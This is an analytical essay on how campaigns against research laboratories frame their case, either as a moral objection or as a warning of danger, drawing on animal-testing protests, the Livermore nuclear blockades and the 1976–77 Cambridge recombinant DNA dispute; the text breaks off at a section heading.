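# Moral-objection and risk-based framing in protests against research laboratories

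## What the two framings are and how to tell them apart

Campaigns against research laboratories try to stop or change the work of one laboratory or a whole field. They have targeted animal experiments, nuclear weapons design, genetic engineering, work on dangerous viruses and, more recently, the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Campaigners mainly argue either that the research is wrong in itself or that it could cause an accident or a catastrophe. Activists and scholars disagree about which argument is more effective at persuading the public and laboratory staff, and at changing policy.

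In April 2026, animal welfare activists stormed Ridglan Farms, a beagle breeding and research facility in Wisconsin, to take the dogs away, and police made dozens of arrests, according to ABC7's *Wisconsin beagle research facility that drew protests is closing* (2026). In Fort Collins, Colorado, Fox News reported that residents and some academics opposed a bat laboratory at Colorado State University because they thought it posed an unnecessary risk of leaks to the surrounding region. Much of the Fort Collins dispute was about containment, which would not have resolved the Ridglan activists' objection.

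### What a frame is

Sociologists call a campaign's account of its cause a frame. The term comes from Erving Goffman, who used it in 1974 for the mental schemes by which people make sense of events. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviewed the research that followed and divided framing into three tasks. Diagnosis identifies what is wrong and who is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a solution and a plan for achieving it. The third task is to give bystanders a reason to take part.

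A campaign like the one at Ridglan might argue that dogs are suffering and the breeder is to blame (the diagnosis), that the breeder should close and the dogs should go to homes (the remedy), and that anyone who knows about it has a duty to act (the motive). In Fort Collins, the diagnosis would be dangerous viruses close to people's houses, the remedy would be a halt to construction, and the motive would be the safety of one's own family.

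Diagnosis matters most for telling the two framings apart, partly because it narrows the choice of remedy. Allies also quarrel over it. Benford studied the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s and found peace groups bitterly divided over what lay behind the nuclear threat. The causes they proposed included a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism and the superpowers. People who blamed moral decline and people who blamed runaway technology could join the same protest at a laboratory and still want different things from it.

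Motive is a less reliable guide. Benford found that activists in the same movement gave one another four kinds of reason for taking part: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and action was a duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they felt that anything they did would help, and they compensated by talking about duty. A campaign about the danger of nuclear war therefore came to rely on moral language to keep its own members involved, and classifying campaigns by how moral they sound would mistake it for a moral objection.

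Framing theory partly explains why some frames catch on, but it doesn't settle which of these two works better. Benford and Snow trace a frame's appeal to its credibility and salience. Credibility depends on whether the campaign is consistent, whether it can point to evidence in the world, and whether the audience trusts the speakers. Salience depends on whether the message touches values central to people's lives, fits their daily experience and matches the stories of their culture. Warnings of danger seem to depend more on evidence and trusted speakers, and the disarmament groups did recruit former members of the defence establishment as speakers. Moral condemnation seems to depend more on values. But Benford and Snow present most of these links as hypotheses, and the advice drawn from such work can conflict. Polletta and Chen (2011) list clarity, focus and coherence among the marks of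 a persuasive frame, while Gerhards and Rucht, whom Benford and Snow cite, proposed that a frame covering more problems reaches more groups, provided that the problems plausibly connect.

### The safety test

Suppose that someone proved the laboratory safe. Would the protesters go home?

If they would stay, their argument is a moral-objection framing: the research is wrong in itself and would remain wrong if it were perfectly safe. If they would leave, it is a risk-based framing: the research should stop or change because it may cause serious harm, and the objection lapses once the danger is gone. (Survey researchers put a similar question to the public and call continued opposition "consequence insensitivity".)

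Some campaigns' names show which framing they use. The March to Abolish Animal Testing, for example, makes a demand that no improvement in laboratory safety would meet. It planned a 207-mile walk in September 2026 from Albany, New York, to the gates of Marshall BioResources, and Save the Dogs UK's *Two marches. Fourteen days. One company* called supporters to companion marches in London and Huntingdon.

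In this test, "safe" must mean free of danger to people and to the world outside the experiment. What happens to a dog in an invasive experiment is not a risk in this sense, because it is part of the procedure and the experimenter knows about it beforehand. Without this restriction, every complaint about cruelty would also count as a complaint about safety, and the test could not distinguish the two framings.

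The proof of safety is also hypothetical, and many people fear consequences that nobody can foresee. In *Rampaging monsters* (1995), the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who taught at the same Colorado State University, opened his discussion of the dangers of genetic engineering with a Ray Bradbury story about this fear. A tourist visiting the age of the dinosaurs steps off the path, kills a butterfly, and returns to find himself a political prisoner under totalitarian rule. Someone with this fear about a new technology may well reply that no proof of safety could ever be good enough. That reply is still about risk, because the person doubts that the proof will ever arrive and hasn't said what they would do if it did.

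### Older versions of the distinction

Philosophers of biotechnology make nearly the same distinction between intrinsic objections, which are to the process itself regardless of its consequences, and extrinsic objections, which are to the harm that may follow. Applying this distinction to genetically modified crops in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, Comstock found no justifiable basis for the intrinsic objections and some merit in the extrinsic ones, but not enough to justify giving up the crops altogether. This suggests that campaigners who want the work to end could fall short with either framing, since opponents can reject a moral objection entirely, and a risk objection may succeed but bring only safeguards.

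In *The Frankenstein Syndrome*, Rollin (1995) sorted worries about genetically engineered animals into forbidden acts, dangerous results and harm to the creature. The worry about forbidden acts is that "there are certain things humans were not meant to do", and under that heading Rollin discussed theology, the integrity of species and the mixing of human and animal traits. This is an intrinsic objection, whereas the worry about dangerous results is extrinsic.

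Harm to the animal fits neither category well. An engineered animal's suffering results from the engineering, so the objection is extrinsic on a literal reading. Yet Rollin (1995), in *The plight of the creature*, called animal welfare a "purely moral challenge" and distinguished it from danger for a reason unrelated to consequences. Dangers threaten everybody, and especially genetic engineers, who handle the animals and whose research would be severely restricted after a catastrophe. Self-interest is therefore enough to make all sides care about containment, but it gives nobody a reason to care about the animal. In *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture* (1996), Rollin called concerns about risk "an admixture of ethics and prudence" and animal welfare the purely ethical problem.

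The safety test classes harm to the animal as a moral objection, because a laboratory can become safe for its neighbours without the animal being any better off. Such objections can still be conditional. Rollin's rule of conservation of welfare, which Thompson traces to a 1986 paper by Rollin, holds roughly that engineering should leave animals no worse off than the stock they came from. A protester who accepts that rule would stop protesting if the suffering ended, but an abolitionist, who objects to any use of animals in laboratories, would not. Proof of safety for humans would satisfy neither of them, so the test can't tell them apart.

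### The recklessness charge

The two framings do not cover everything between them. Exposing people to a grave danger without asking them is a wrong in its own right, even when nothing happens. A driver who races through a village at night and hits nobody has still wronged the people asleep there. The recklessness charge is this accusation brought against a laboratory, and it has three premises:

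1. The danger is real.
2. The people exposed to it have not agreed to it.
3. The benefit of the research does not justify exposing them.

Experts can dispute the premise that the danger is real, as they did in Fort Collins. The head of the bat project there called some of the claims about it "beyond ridiculous", according to The Denver Post's *A one-of-a-kind bat research facility coming to Fort Collins* (2023). In the satirical essay *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) dismisses the scenarios popular in biosecurity as "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and directs the same suspicion at AI companies. She defends virology by saying that virologists work under institutional, local and federal rules and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". A scientist can therefore reject the charge of danger against one field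 on the facts and readily make it against another.

Expertise matters much less to the premise about consent. Fox News reported that the university and the National Institutes of Health, the federal agency that funds medical research, answered the residents by pointing to a transparent approval process with plenty of public notice. But people can be told of a plan without agreeing to it, and a virologist is no better placed than anyone else to say how much agreement is needed from neighbours. Expertise can settle only part of the premise about benefit. Yellow Scene's *CSU to Build taxpayer-Funded Facility for Bat Breeding and Research* (2024) asked, "Does the risk outweigh the reward?" Scientists can estimate how much bat research might help prevent disease, but how much danger a town should accept in return is a question of value.

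If the danger is not real, though, the other two premises don't matter, because nobody needs to consent to a danger that does not exist. The charge therefore falls on the risk side of the safety test despite its moral tone. If the laboratory is proved safe, the accusation no longer applies to its future work, though the laboratory may still owe people an apology for risks it took in the past, even if no harm resulted. Consent can also answer the charge, but not a plain warning. If the whole town voted freely for the laboratory, knowing the odds, a resident could still think the vote foolish but could no longer complain that the scientists had imposed the danger on everyone.

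The charge also gives a risk campaign victims and a culprit, which a warning alone lacks. A hazard becomes an injustice when somebody has chosen it on other people's behalf. The sociologist William Gamson argued that every frame that moves people to collective action contains a sense of injustice. Benford and Snow found little support for such a broad claim, but they agreed that injustice frames appear in most movements for political or economic change.

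### Accident risk and use risk

Rollin's list of the dangers that any self-interested person would guard against includes both an accident risk, the "containment of dangerous animals", and a use risk, the "restriction of monstrous weaponry". Accident risk comes from the laboratory's own work, through a leak, an escape or a loss of control, while use risk comes from what others later do with the laboratory's product. Thicker walls reduce accident risk but do nothing about a weapon that leaves the laboratory with authorization.

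A single laboratory can pose both accident and use risks. The Fort Collins facility will do some testing and also supply bats to other American laboratories for research on viruses such as Ebola and Nipah, according to The Washington Times (2025). From the standpoint of people in Fort Collins, a leak at the facility would be an accident, while a leak at another laboratory that bought its bats would be a use risk. So the safety test has to be applied to both the laboratory and its product, and a protester may well answer differently for each.

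### Three hard cases

Pacifists outside a nuclear weapons laboratory may all say that it is wrong to build instruments of mass killing, but for different reasons. Some fear that the weapons will be used in a war, so their objection is to a risk. Others object morally, because they hold that a threat to kill millions is wrong even if nobody ever carries it out. Proof that no warhead could ever go off by accident would satisfy neither group, but proof that nobody would ever fire the weapons would satisfy the first.

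A neighbour who fears plutonium from the same laboratory is a simpler case. The neighbour fears an accident, and sound containment would end that fear. Moving the laboratory three hundred miles away very likely would too, though the pacifist would see that as no improvement. The neighbour may not object to nuclear weapons and may even be glad that the country has them. But if the complaint is that "they never asked us", it has become a recklessness charge, and moving the laboratory only passes the grievance on to another town.

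Some protesters say that AI developers are gambling with people's lives. Their language is moral and their anger may be as great as any at Ridglan, but they are accusing developers of recklessness, which rests on a claim about danger that AI researchers can dispute. The accusation would fail if the systems could not escape human control and nobody could use them to cause mass harm. A protester who thinks it wrong to build a machine that rivals human beings, however well it behaves, is making a different argument and would keep protesting even if both conditions were met.

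### What would count as working

Three outcomes are worth comparing. Public support is the share of people who side with the campaign's demand in a survey or ballot. Crowd size is poor evidence of public support, since framing researchers have long distinguished getting people to agree from getting them to act. Defection means an employee refusing work, resigning or publicly dissenting because of what the laboratory does, so a researcher who leaves for better pay does not count. Policy change is a change in what a government, a funder or the laboratory itself permits, pays for or does.

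A campaign can achieve one of these without the others, and it is hard to show that its framing achieved any of them. The closure of Ridglan Farms, for example, is hard to credit to moral objection alone. Activists took 30 dogs in a break-in in March 2026, a larger group stormed the site in April, and in June a rescue organisation announced that the site would close permanently. But ABC7 also reported that Ridglan had agreed in October 2025 to give up its state breeding licence from 1 July, in a deal to avoid prosecution on felony charges of mistreating animals. The storming cannot have caused that deal, which came six months earlier. Years of earlier opposition might have contributed, but the finding against the company was narrower than the activists' claims. A special prosecutor had determined that its eye procedures violated state veterinary standards. (The company denied mistreating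 animals.) Money also played a part, since the rescue organisation bought about 1,500 of the beagles in April.

Even a clearer sequence of events would leave a selection problem. Campaigns deliberately choose frames to suit the audience and the opponent, as Benford and Snow stress. If a campaign talks about leaks because the regulator can act only on leaks, and then wins, the regulator's powers may explain the victory better than the argument does. Reputation can also distort the comparison. Rangkuty (2023), in *Freedom for all living things, human and nonhuman*, a bachelor's thesis on the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front, started from the hypothesis that groups stigmatised for their beliefs rely more on values the public already holds. Stigma also makes it harder to win, so if the hypothesis is right, a frame that unpopular groups favour will have a poor record whatever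 its merits.

Most campaigns also use several frames at once. Opponents of the Fort Collins laboratory have called it cruel, a waste of tax dollars and a danger to the public, and Yellow Scene reported all three complaints in a single article. If the university had given up the project, each set of critics could have claimed the credit. Counting arguments in newspapers also partly measures what editors like to print. Rollin complained in *The Frankenstein Syndrome* that the media decide what passes for an ethical issue and favour whatever they can present as black-and-white extremes.

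The largest gap in the evidence is on failed campaigns, which tend to dissolve without leaving an archive, and scholars have not filled it. Benford (1997) was still calling for systematic empirical studies of framing more than two decades after Goffman's book, and three years later Benford and Snow cited a study of feminism in the Czech Republic as one of the few on failed framing. A collection made up mostly of successes can show that campaigns using a frame sometimes win, but not that the frame improves their odds.

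Researchers can partly avoid these problems when studying public support by showing different arguments to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. They cannot randomly assign arguments to a laboratory's staff or a legislature, so evidence about defections and policy change has to come from the order of events and the reasons people gave when they resigned or voted. People also frame those reasons for an audience.

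## The case for condemning the research as wrong

Campaigners who prefer condemning the research to warning of its dangers say a great strength of this approach is that no safeguard can answer their objection. They also hold that condemnation draws in people who know no activists, and keeps them going through years of failure because their duty remains even when they get no results. Condemnation also leaves a laboratory's employees less room for compromise, because a researcher who decides that the work is wrong has a reason to stop, rather than the good reason to stay and make it safer that comes with deciding it is dangerous.

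### Recruiting strangers

Sociologists have usually argued that people join a movement because a friend or relative already belongs. In *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995), James Jasper and Jane Poulsen argued that people without such ties can be recruited by a moral shock, an event or image so disturbing that it moves them to protest.

Jasper and Poulsen surveyed 273 protesters at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California, in 1984, and 270 in New York and 30 in Berkeley at protests against animal experiments in 1988 (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2011, *Selection and Response Bias in Protest Surveys*). They asked how people had come to take part. Friends, family and earlier activism mattered more to the anti-nuclear protesters, while the animal rights protesters had more often started with something disturbing they had seen or read. Wrenn (2023), in *Shocked or Satiated?*, draws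 a similar contrast between the animal rights movement and the civil rights movement, which could call on churches, families and classmates.

The comparison is useful because the main danger from a power plant is an accident, whereas the protesters in New York and Berkeley objected to what experimenters do on purpose. But it can't show how people came to oppose nuclear weapons, which pacifists condemn outright. People who live near a reactor may also know one another already, which could explain some of the difference. Walgrave and Verhulst complain that Jasper and Poulsen never explained how they sampled the crowds, beyond writing that "we feel our sampling yielded no obvious biases". The samples also included only people who had turned up, not those who saw the same pictures and stayed at home.

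Another problem with treating the study as evidence for moral condemnation is that accidents also shock people. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, activists on both American coasts took up civil disobedience against nuclear power. Condemnation may offer a steadier supply of shocks, because an animal experiment produces disturbing pictures even when it goes as planned, while a reactor produces them only when something goes wrong.

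Corey Lee Wrenn, the sociologist who has argued most forcefully that moral shocks have limits, was herself changed by one. In *A Month of Vegan Research* (2013), she recalls growing up in a rural Appalachian town where animal rights was an alien idea. At 13 she saw a cooking programme that showed pigs' heads hanging in a butcher's shop, and she immediately became a vegetarian. She then wrote to the campaign group PETA, which sent her similar material.

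Wrenn (2013), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, reviewed research on moral shocks and concluded that images of suffering can help recruitment, but only where they fit beliefs and identities that people already have. In a society that broadly accepts using animals humanely, a viewer who sees a caged dog may conclude that it needs a bigger cage. An abolitionist who relies on the picture alone may then win support for better treatment of animals rather than for an end to their use.

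For *Shocked or Satiated?*, Wrenn interviewed 25 animal rights activists by email. Twelve used shocking material, half of them with reservations. Among those who did not, six feared that it drove people away, and seven said that other tactics worked better. Many respondents also limited how much of this material they viewed, to avoid burning out. Most respondents probably came from Wrenn's own Twitter following and knew her work, so the proportions are weak evidence about activists in general. But she also cites a survey by the research group Faunalytics in which about one in five paid activists, and one in ten volunteers, believed that advocacy had left them with secondary stress or trauma. This evidence counts against the claim that condemnation keeps activists campaigning, at least where they rely on horrifying material to renew it.

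### What campaigners took from Singer and Regan

The people who picketed laboratories in the 1970s and 1980s took most of their argument from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* appeared in 1975. Pallotta (2005), in *Becoming an Animal Rights Activist*, sets out the version that activists absorbed, in which any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. Speciesism, Singer's term for discounting an animal's pain because of its species, is therefore a prejudice like racism. Equal consideration doesn't require equal treatment, since a child needs to learn to read and a pig may need only food, space and the company of other pigs.

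Singer thought laboratories were especially vulnerable to this argument because experimenters study animals for their resemblance to people, but deny that resemblance when asked whether the experiment is fair. He singled out psychologists, whose experiments he considered among the most painful and whose results he often found trivial.

The triviality matters because Singer is a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences. For him, causing severe pain for a trivial result is plainly wrong, but an experiment that spared far more suffering than it caused could in principle be justified. The American philosopher Tom Regan rejected this justification in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that a creature with desires, memories and a welfare of its own has inherent value, and therefore a right not to be treated merely as a means to others' benefit. He held that no amount of medical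 progress outweighs that right, and concluded that science should stop using animals altogether.

Campaigners who follow Singer have to show that an experiment's benefits don't justify the pain it causes, and scientists can dispute this much as they dispute claims about danger. Those who follow Regan can concede every medical benefit and still object, though they then have to justify their position to the parents of sick children. A survey question about consequence insensitivity, meaning whether people would object regardless of the benefits, would separate the two groups. Singer might accept a sufficiently beneficial experiment, even though his objection has nothing to do with danger to people.

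Campaigners blurred the difference between Singer's position and Regan's. Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher who took Singer's evening course in 1974, came away believing that animals that feel pain "have the fundamental right not to be harmed", a view much closer to Regan's. Pallotta likewise describes a movement that drew on Singer for its philosophy but wanted abolition.

A principle this general also applies outside laboratories, so someone who accepts it has as much reason to picket a farm. Pallotta treats becoming vegan as the first stage of joining the movement. *An Attitude Survey of Animal Rights Activists* found that nearly half of 402 people surveyed at a rally in Washington thought animal research should not be the movement's main focus. A campaign against one laboratory can therefore recruit people who soon turn to other issues.

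### The cats at the museum

Spira had been a merchant seaman and a union dissident before he became a teacher, and he thought the animal movement badly needed a win. *Fighting to Win* (1985), his own account in the collection *In Defense of Animals*, describes his search for a single injustice with a limited and achievable remedy. In the summer of 1975 he found one a few blocks from his home, at the American Museum of Natural History, where the psychologist Lester Aronson and his assistant Madeline Cooper were studying how surgery changed the sexual behaviour of cats. Spira requested the grant papers under the Freedom of Information Act, which cost him 62 cents in total, and spent a year preparing.

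In *Animal Rights*, a report for *Science*, Wade (1976) wrote that the researchers had proposed in their grant applications to deafen and blind cats, destroy their sense of smell, remove parts of their brains, cut the nerves of the penis and castrate them. The researchers never carried out the blinding or the deafening. The National Institutes of Health had paid $412,143 for the work over 15 years.

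Spira wanted a case that would put his opponents on the defensive as soon as he described it. Most visitors did not know that the museum experimented on animals. The animals were household pets, the subject was sex, and the benefit to medicine was hard to see. His central question to the public was whether they wanted their taxes spent on mutilating cats to observe "the sexual performance of crippled felines". One demonstrator told reporters that some people might not care about animals, "but it's our money". Pettit (2017), in *The great cat mutilation*, counted nine references to tax money in one full-page advertisement of May 1977.

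The pickets began in the summer of 1976 and returned every weekend for 18 months. By Wade's count, the museum received about 400 letters of protest in June, 650 in July and 1,500 in August. It also received bomb threats. Spira's steering committee aimed to close the whole department of animal behaviour, not just stop the cat study. Edward Koch, then a New York congressman, toured the laboratory and asked what the government had got for its money. Afterwards, according to Spira, 120 members of Congress joined Koch in questioning the funding.

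By December 1977 the museum had dismantled the laboratory. Spira writes that the National Institutes of Health had stopped funding the experiments. Pettit, who worked from the museum's archives, writes that Aronson retired without seeking to renew his grant, and that the museum soon dissolved the long-troubled department. Aronson was 66 and already planning to retire when the protests began, so the campaign may only have hastened the end of the experiments, although his retirement alone would not have closed the department.

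The affair supports the claim that safeguards can't answer a moral objection. Koch saw clean cages and about 35 cats that did not seem to be in pain, yet he went on to lead the questioning in Congress. Wade thought the charge that the museum kept its cats badly was groundless and the allegations of sadism were absurd. But he still put the ethical question to his scientific readers, asking what they would say to superior beings from Andromeda who regretfully needed a few million humans for research of "quite considerable merit".

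But people had been condemning animal experiments for a century without such a victory. Spira complains that antivivisection societies had been "hollering" for all or nothing while the number of animals in American laboratories rose from a few thousand to over 70 million. His campaign therefore stood out for its choice of target and its demand, rather than for its moral condemnation. The museum could meet the demand easily, since the experiments involved about 60 cats and most of the institution had nothing to do with them. The narrow target also isolated Aronson from other scientists, who might have united against a general attack on research.

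The complaint about waste makes it harder still to credit condemnation. Wade found that other scientists had never cited 14 of the 21 papers from the cat study, and Pettit argues that concern about wasted taxes soon eclipsed concern about the animals. But anger about the cats seems likely to have kept pickets outside a museum for 18 months, since waste alone probably would not have done so over a grant averaging $27,000 a year. The best reading is that condemnation drew the protesters, while the narrow demand and the talk of taxes gave officials a way to satisfy them.

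The condemnation failed as a message to employees. Some placards read "Castrate the Scientists", though Spira later called it a mistake to vilify researchers. Aronson defended his work to the end, and his colleague Ethel Tobach still insisted in 2006 that he and Cooper had loved the cats and cared for them well. People who believe they are kind to their animals will find it hard to see themselves as torturers.

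### Moral witness at Livermore

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, east of San Francisco Bay, and Los Alamos had together designed every nuclear weapon in the American arsenal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why arms protesters in US turn to civil disobedience*. Activists founded the Livermore Action Group in Berkeley in October 1981. It wanted global disarmament, a less militarised society and a fairer distribution of wealth. As a first step, it sought to halt the design, development and testing of all nuclear weapons, according to TriCollege Libraries' *Livermore Action Group Collected Records*.

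Police arrested 170 people at the group's first action in February 1982, according to *Chapter I (May-December 1982)* of *Direct Action*, Luke Hauser's novel about the group. On 21 June thousands came, some in T-shirts reading "Stop the Bomb Where It Starts". *Blockading the Bombmakers* (Stallone, 1982) describes demonstrators at every entrance before dawn and police making arrests by 5:30. As soon as the police had cleared one line of blockaders, another formed down the road, and officers had to walk over and again announce the offence, photograph each person and handcuff them.

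Many blockaders understood a blockade as moral witness, a public refusal to go along with something evil, worth making whether or not it succeeds. Nobody could expect it to stop weapons design for longer than a morning. Hauser's narrator places the practice in a tradition running from Henry David Thoreau, who refused to pay taxes to a government that upheld slavery, to Martin Luther King and the Berrigan brothers, Catholic priests who went to prison for protesting against war. Pacifists reason that a nation can't use or threaten to use a weapon that nobody has agreed to build. Everyone who helps design one therefore shares responsibility for the killing, and so, to a lesser degree, does every citizen who lets the work go on undisturbed. Citizens can withdraw their consent by sitting down in the road.

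The religious version is clearest in the Good Friday services that Christians continued to hold at the laboratory. The Nuclear Resister reported that at the twentieth, about 150 people heard a sermon by a nun and walked the Stations of the Cross, which follow Jesus from his condemnation to his burial. Some lay down at a gate as if dead, and police arrested 62 people, many of whom were kneeling in prayer. By walking the Stations at a weapons laboratory, the worshippers connected its products with a state's execution of an innocent man.

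Protesters held services for two decades at a laboratory that was still working on nuclear weapons, which is good evidence that people can keep condemning research even when they fail to stop it. Jacobsson and Lindblom (2016), in *Animal Rights Activism*, offer an explanation from their study of Swedish animal rights groups and a Swedish group in the Plowshares movement, which takes direct action against weapons. Following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, they argue that activists treat their ideals as sacred, meaning valuable in themselves, and get their energy from staying close to them. On this account, a blockader who refuses to cooperate with nuclear weapons work has achieved something even if the work continues. A participant writing in Waging Nonviolence's *Livermore, thirty years on* (2012) remembered civil disobedience above all as an introduction to "a way of being".

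Churches, however, also have clergy, congregations and Good Friday every year. The Livermore Action Group had none of these and lasted only until 1985. According to research reviewed by Wrenn, peace activists persist partly because of mutual support and the way they arrange their lives. Moral condemnation may need an institution like a church to last. Both groups also raised concerns about danger. The worshippers adapted their Stations of the Cross to the current dangers of nuclear weapons, and the Action Group especially wanted to stop first-strike weapons, which many people feared would make war more likely.

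The laboratory's staff also had a moral argument. Jack Kahn, an associate director, told The Christian Science Monitor that employees and protesters had similar goals but that peace required negotiating from "a point of strength". Someone who believes nuclear weapons prevent war can hear the whole case for condemnation and still conclude that they have a duty to keep working. Some weapons workers did resign, but people will find a clear instruction in condemnation only if they already believe, or come to believe, that the work is wrong.

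### Demands that nobody can grant

The Livermore group also demanded an end to weapons design, which only Washington could order. A director who agreed to it would have given up the laboratory's main purpose. The museum, by contrast, could close a department and remain a museum. Contract-testing companies such as Huntingdon Life Sciences, which depended on animal tests, were more like Livermore. An absolute demand is hardest to win where the research is the institution's reason for existing, and people who condemn the research most want to close those laboratories.

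By the autumn of 1983 the Action Group had doubts about its approach, though more about tactics than principle. Three months after that June's blockade, Haber (1983) reported in *Livermore Action Group Adopts New Strategy, Fall 1983* that the group planned to broaden its public support. Members had come to think that emphasizing civil disobedience excluded people who weren't prepared to take part in it. Although a blockader may count an arrest as a success in itself, a movement that wants Congress to act also needs support from people who would never risk arrest.

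Spira kept the absolute aim but asked for something smaller. His next major target was the Draize test, in which technicians put a substance into rabbits' eyes and check for damage a day later. In April 1980 his coalition ran a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that asked, "How many rabbits does Revlon blind for beauty's sake?" The accusation was as moral as any at Livermore, but the demand was for money to develop a test without animals, and Spira had asked the company for one-hundredth of one per cent of its gross revenue. Within a year Revlon offered $250,000 a year for at least three years, and Avon soon contributed too.

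Abolitionists objected to this approach even during the museum campaign. Eleanor Seiling, whose group's leaflet had first led Spira to the cat experiments, told Wade that Aronson was no different from thousands of other researchers and that the "vendetta" against him was futile. She wanted to change the system. If experimenting on animals is wrong in itself, it is wrong in every laboratory, and a campaign that singles out the most frivolous experiment may leave people more comfortable with the rest. Wrenn's worry that viewers who see suffering will conclude that animals need kinder treatment applies here too.

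Spira replied that dreaming of abolition did nothing for the animals that would suffer tomorrow. But his method gives up some of the strength that condemnation was supposed to have. Revlon satisfied his coalition with a research grant that would not have satisfied a strict abolitionist, and the coalition moved on to other companies while the Draize test was still in use.

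## The case for warning of danger

A campaign that condemns research as immoral often has to change people's ethics before it can win their support. Campaigners who warn of danger instead think they can skip that step, because almost everyone already fears infection and radiation. Someone who eats meat and supports nuclear deterrence may have no moral objection to any laboratory but still oppose one that could leak into the street outside.

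These campaigners make three other claims. The first is that governments already have powers to deal with danger. A city can inspect a building, fine its owner or close it to protect public health, but few cities have an official who rules on whether research is immoral. The second is that evidence bears more directly on a danger than on a moral principle, so a sceptic can change sides without changing values. The third is that scientists can accept a warning without admitting that they are bad people. A biologist who agrees with a warning may only have to install an air lock, whereas Lester Aronson could hardly have agreed with the pickets outside the American Museum of Natural History without condemning years of his own work.

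Husbands (2018), in *The challenge of framing for efforts to mitigate the risks*, offers some support for the claim about scientists. The paper is about "dual use" research in the life sciences, which others could use to cause harm, such as the bird flu experiments behind later disputes over gain-of-function policy. Husbands argues that scientists respond better to talk of their responsibilities than of requirements, particularly at first. But the evidence comes from a case study and scientific organisations' outreach, and the contrast is between duty and compulsion. Responsibility is also a moral idea, so scientists may be willing to hear moral language as long as nobody is accusing them.

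### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, often by inserting it into bacteria that copy it as they multiply. The scientists doing this work were among the first to warn about it. In 1974 leading researchers agreed to suspend some experiments until they could assess the hazards, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss precautions. The National Institutes of Health then wrote guidelines that ranked experiments by how securely a laboratory had to contain them. *Current Opinion* (1976), by a group of Boston members of the radical science organisation Science for the People who opposed the research, describes the two strictest levels. P3 required controlled access, a biohazard sign and negative air pressure to keep air from escaping the laboratory. P4 added air locks, showers and treatment of the waste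 and air.

In 1976 Harvard University planned to renovate a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for genetic research at a higher safety level, and some of its biologists objected, according to Cambridge Day. A local weekly paper published an exposé. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, convened a public hearing on 23 June, the same day the National Institutes of Health released its guidelines.

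Residents packed City Hall. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land" and, by one professor's recollection, a city official dressed as the American flag. In the recording excerpted in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, himself included, didn't understand scientists' abbreviations. He also warned of an accident, though in absurd terms, saying that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein".

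Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium, according to *The late Cambridge Mayor Alfred Vellucci welcomed Life Sciences Labs to Cambridge* (Lev-Ari, 2016). On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium that covered only experiments at containment levels P3 and P4. Science for the People complained that work at lower levels would continue at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with almost no physical barriers. Nobody had measured which combinations of genes were dangerous, so if the guidelines had ranked them wrongly, the permitted experiments could put residents at greater risk than the forbidden ones. The group also objected that Harvard's representatives had chosen the speakers on both sides.

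The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In his letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because it would split into camps that competed for the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He chose nine residents instead, none of them research scientists. They included a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors.

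Sullivan asked them whether research at the P3 level might have "any adverse effect on public health" in the city. To find out, they could hire consultants, request reports from the universities' safety committees, examine plans for the laboratories and take questions from residents. They also had to review how a laboratory would handle an accident such as a fire.

The board finished its report in December, recommending that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines with extra precautions, and the council heard the verdict in January. The Harvard biologist George Wald still opposed the work, and Vellucci tried to extend the moratorium by another 90 days but had to settle for 30, according to Dalton in *DNA, Eventually*. With its extensions, the moratorium lasted seven months.

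On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban on the research and lost. He then voted with the other eight councillors for the board's rules, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Councillor Barbara Ackerman thought the research was worthwhile and that a ban would be futile. If scientists couldn't do the research in their laboratories, she said, they would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

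The Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the federal guidelines binding throughout the city and added several local rules:

- Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train their staff, and include someone from the community on their safety committees.
- P3 experiments could use only bacteria that met a federal standard called EK2, which meant strains weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
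- Laboratories had to make every effort to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers, including in their intestines, and to report unusual illnesses to the health commissioner.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories.
- Violators would pay $200 a day, and the commissioner could close the facility.

The city also prohibited any experiment too hazardous for P3 and EK2.

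Cambridge's law was the first in the country to regulate recombinant DNA research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes*. Harvard disliked it enough to press for federal control of safety standards, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Red Tape and DNA*. But the research continued, the National Institutes of Health rapidly relaxed its guidelines in the early 1980s, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

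The dispute supports most of what advocates of risk warnings claim. Residents didn't need to share a philosophy to worry about an escaped bacterium. The city could use its health powers, lay people could weigh the evidence, and Harvard biologists could object without calling their colleagues evil. But Vellucci's hostility to Harvard also helped turn a building plan into a public event, and a mayor on better terms with the university might not have challenged it. The result also suited people who wanted safer research much better than those who wanted none. Once the board had judged the danger manageable, Vellucci had few arguments left for a ban.

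### The protest at the Academy

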